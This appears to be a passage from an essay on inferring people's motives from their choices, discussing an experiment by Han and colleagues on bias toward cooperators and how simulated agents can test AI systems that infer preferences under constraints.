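Walker and colleagues objected that the right answer in the essay studies depends on how many writers would have refused. Han and colleagues' design avoids this objection. They did not need such a figure, because random assignment made the two groups equally generous on average, whatever the players did.

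There is a possible innocent explanation, which is that participants expected too much of people in general. An optimist would be disappointed by the many defectors in the prisoner's dilemma and keep a high opinion of harmony partners, without misunderstanding either game. But optimism would not explain why half of the participants passed over someone who had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In another version, participants also paid 12.62 cents more for a harmony partner than for a stranger, although an optimist should think about equally well of both. (They paid 7.24 cents more for a stranger than for a partner from the prisoner's dilemma, but that difference could be due to chance.)

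Han and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in two further versions.

| What participants experienced | Average extra payment for the harmony partner |
|---|---|
| Played one game and read about the other | 11.67 cents |
| Played both games, with different partners | 7.78 cents |
| Played both games and learned how each partner behaved in both | 2.14 cents |

The drop from 11.67 to 7.78 could be due to chance. The drop to 2.14 is more convincing, and 2.14 is not reliably different from zero. Han and colleagues conclude that seeing how the same person behaves under different incentives removes the bias.

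The average payment alone cannot establish whether participants had learned to allow for incentives, because the new information could also mask the bias. In the last version, participants saw each partner act once in each game. Someone who ignored the incentives and only counted acts of cooperation would therefore have no reason, on average, to favor either partner. Researchers could test this by showing participants two new people, each in only one game, and seeing whether the extra payment returned.

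The experiment also leaves the players' motives unknown. Nearly 39% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even though defecting would have earned them more whatever their partner did. They may have cared about their partner, followed a norm or misunderstood the payoffs. Han and colleagues also know how much a person gave in another situation, which is enough to check a prediction, but they don't know why the person gave that amount.

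A language model could take the same test by predicting each player's gift from the game and the player's choice. Researchers could then check its predictions against what real people gave. The test would still cover only small sums and two simple games, and all the players were Americans with at least a two-year degree.

### What a failure can prove

Even an unrealistic simulated agent can expose faults in a motive-inference system. The economist Jim Cox, whom Gneezy quotes, makes a similar argument about laboratory experiments. He says that if a theory fails in the laboratory, "then it has failed", even if a field experiment gives a different result.

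Suppose a company claims that its observer allows for constraints. If the observer is told that the Japanese restaurant is closed and still treats an agent's Chinese dinner as strong evidence of taste, the claim is false in a case where the right answer is certain. New facts about human psychology would not change that. A correct answer proves much less, because the observer might still fail when the constraint is a duty, a fear or a preference that has not yet formed.

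A failure also needs careful interpretation. The observer may have misread the description of the scene, as GPT-4o often did in the household stories, or it may have applied expectations that fit real people but not the simulated agents. For example, if most people in a city prefer Chinese food but the tester gave that preference to only half of the agents, an observer that relies on the real proportion will look biased. The tester can avoid this by stating how common each preference is, or by changing only the constraint and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

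We can be most confident that failures will carry over to people when the simulation is easier than real life. Saracay and colleagues make this argument about COSHOP, whose shoppers learn from a single example and never change their minds, yet the assistants still failed. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the shoppers also depend on the assistant more than people do. They learn about a feature only if the assistant brings it up, while a real hiker might remember a pair of boots that hurt, or ask a friend.
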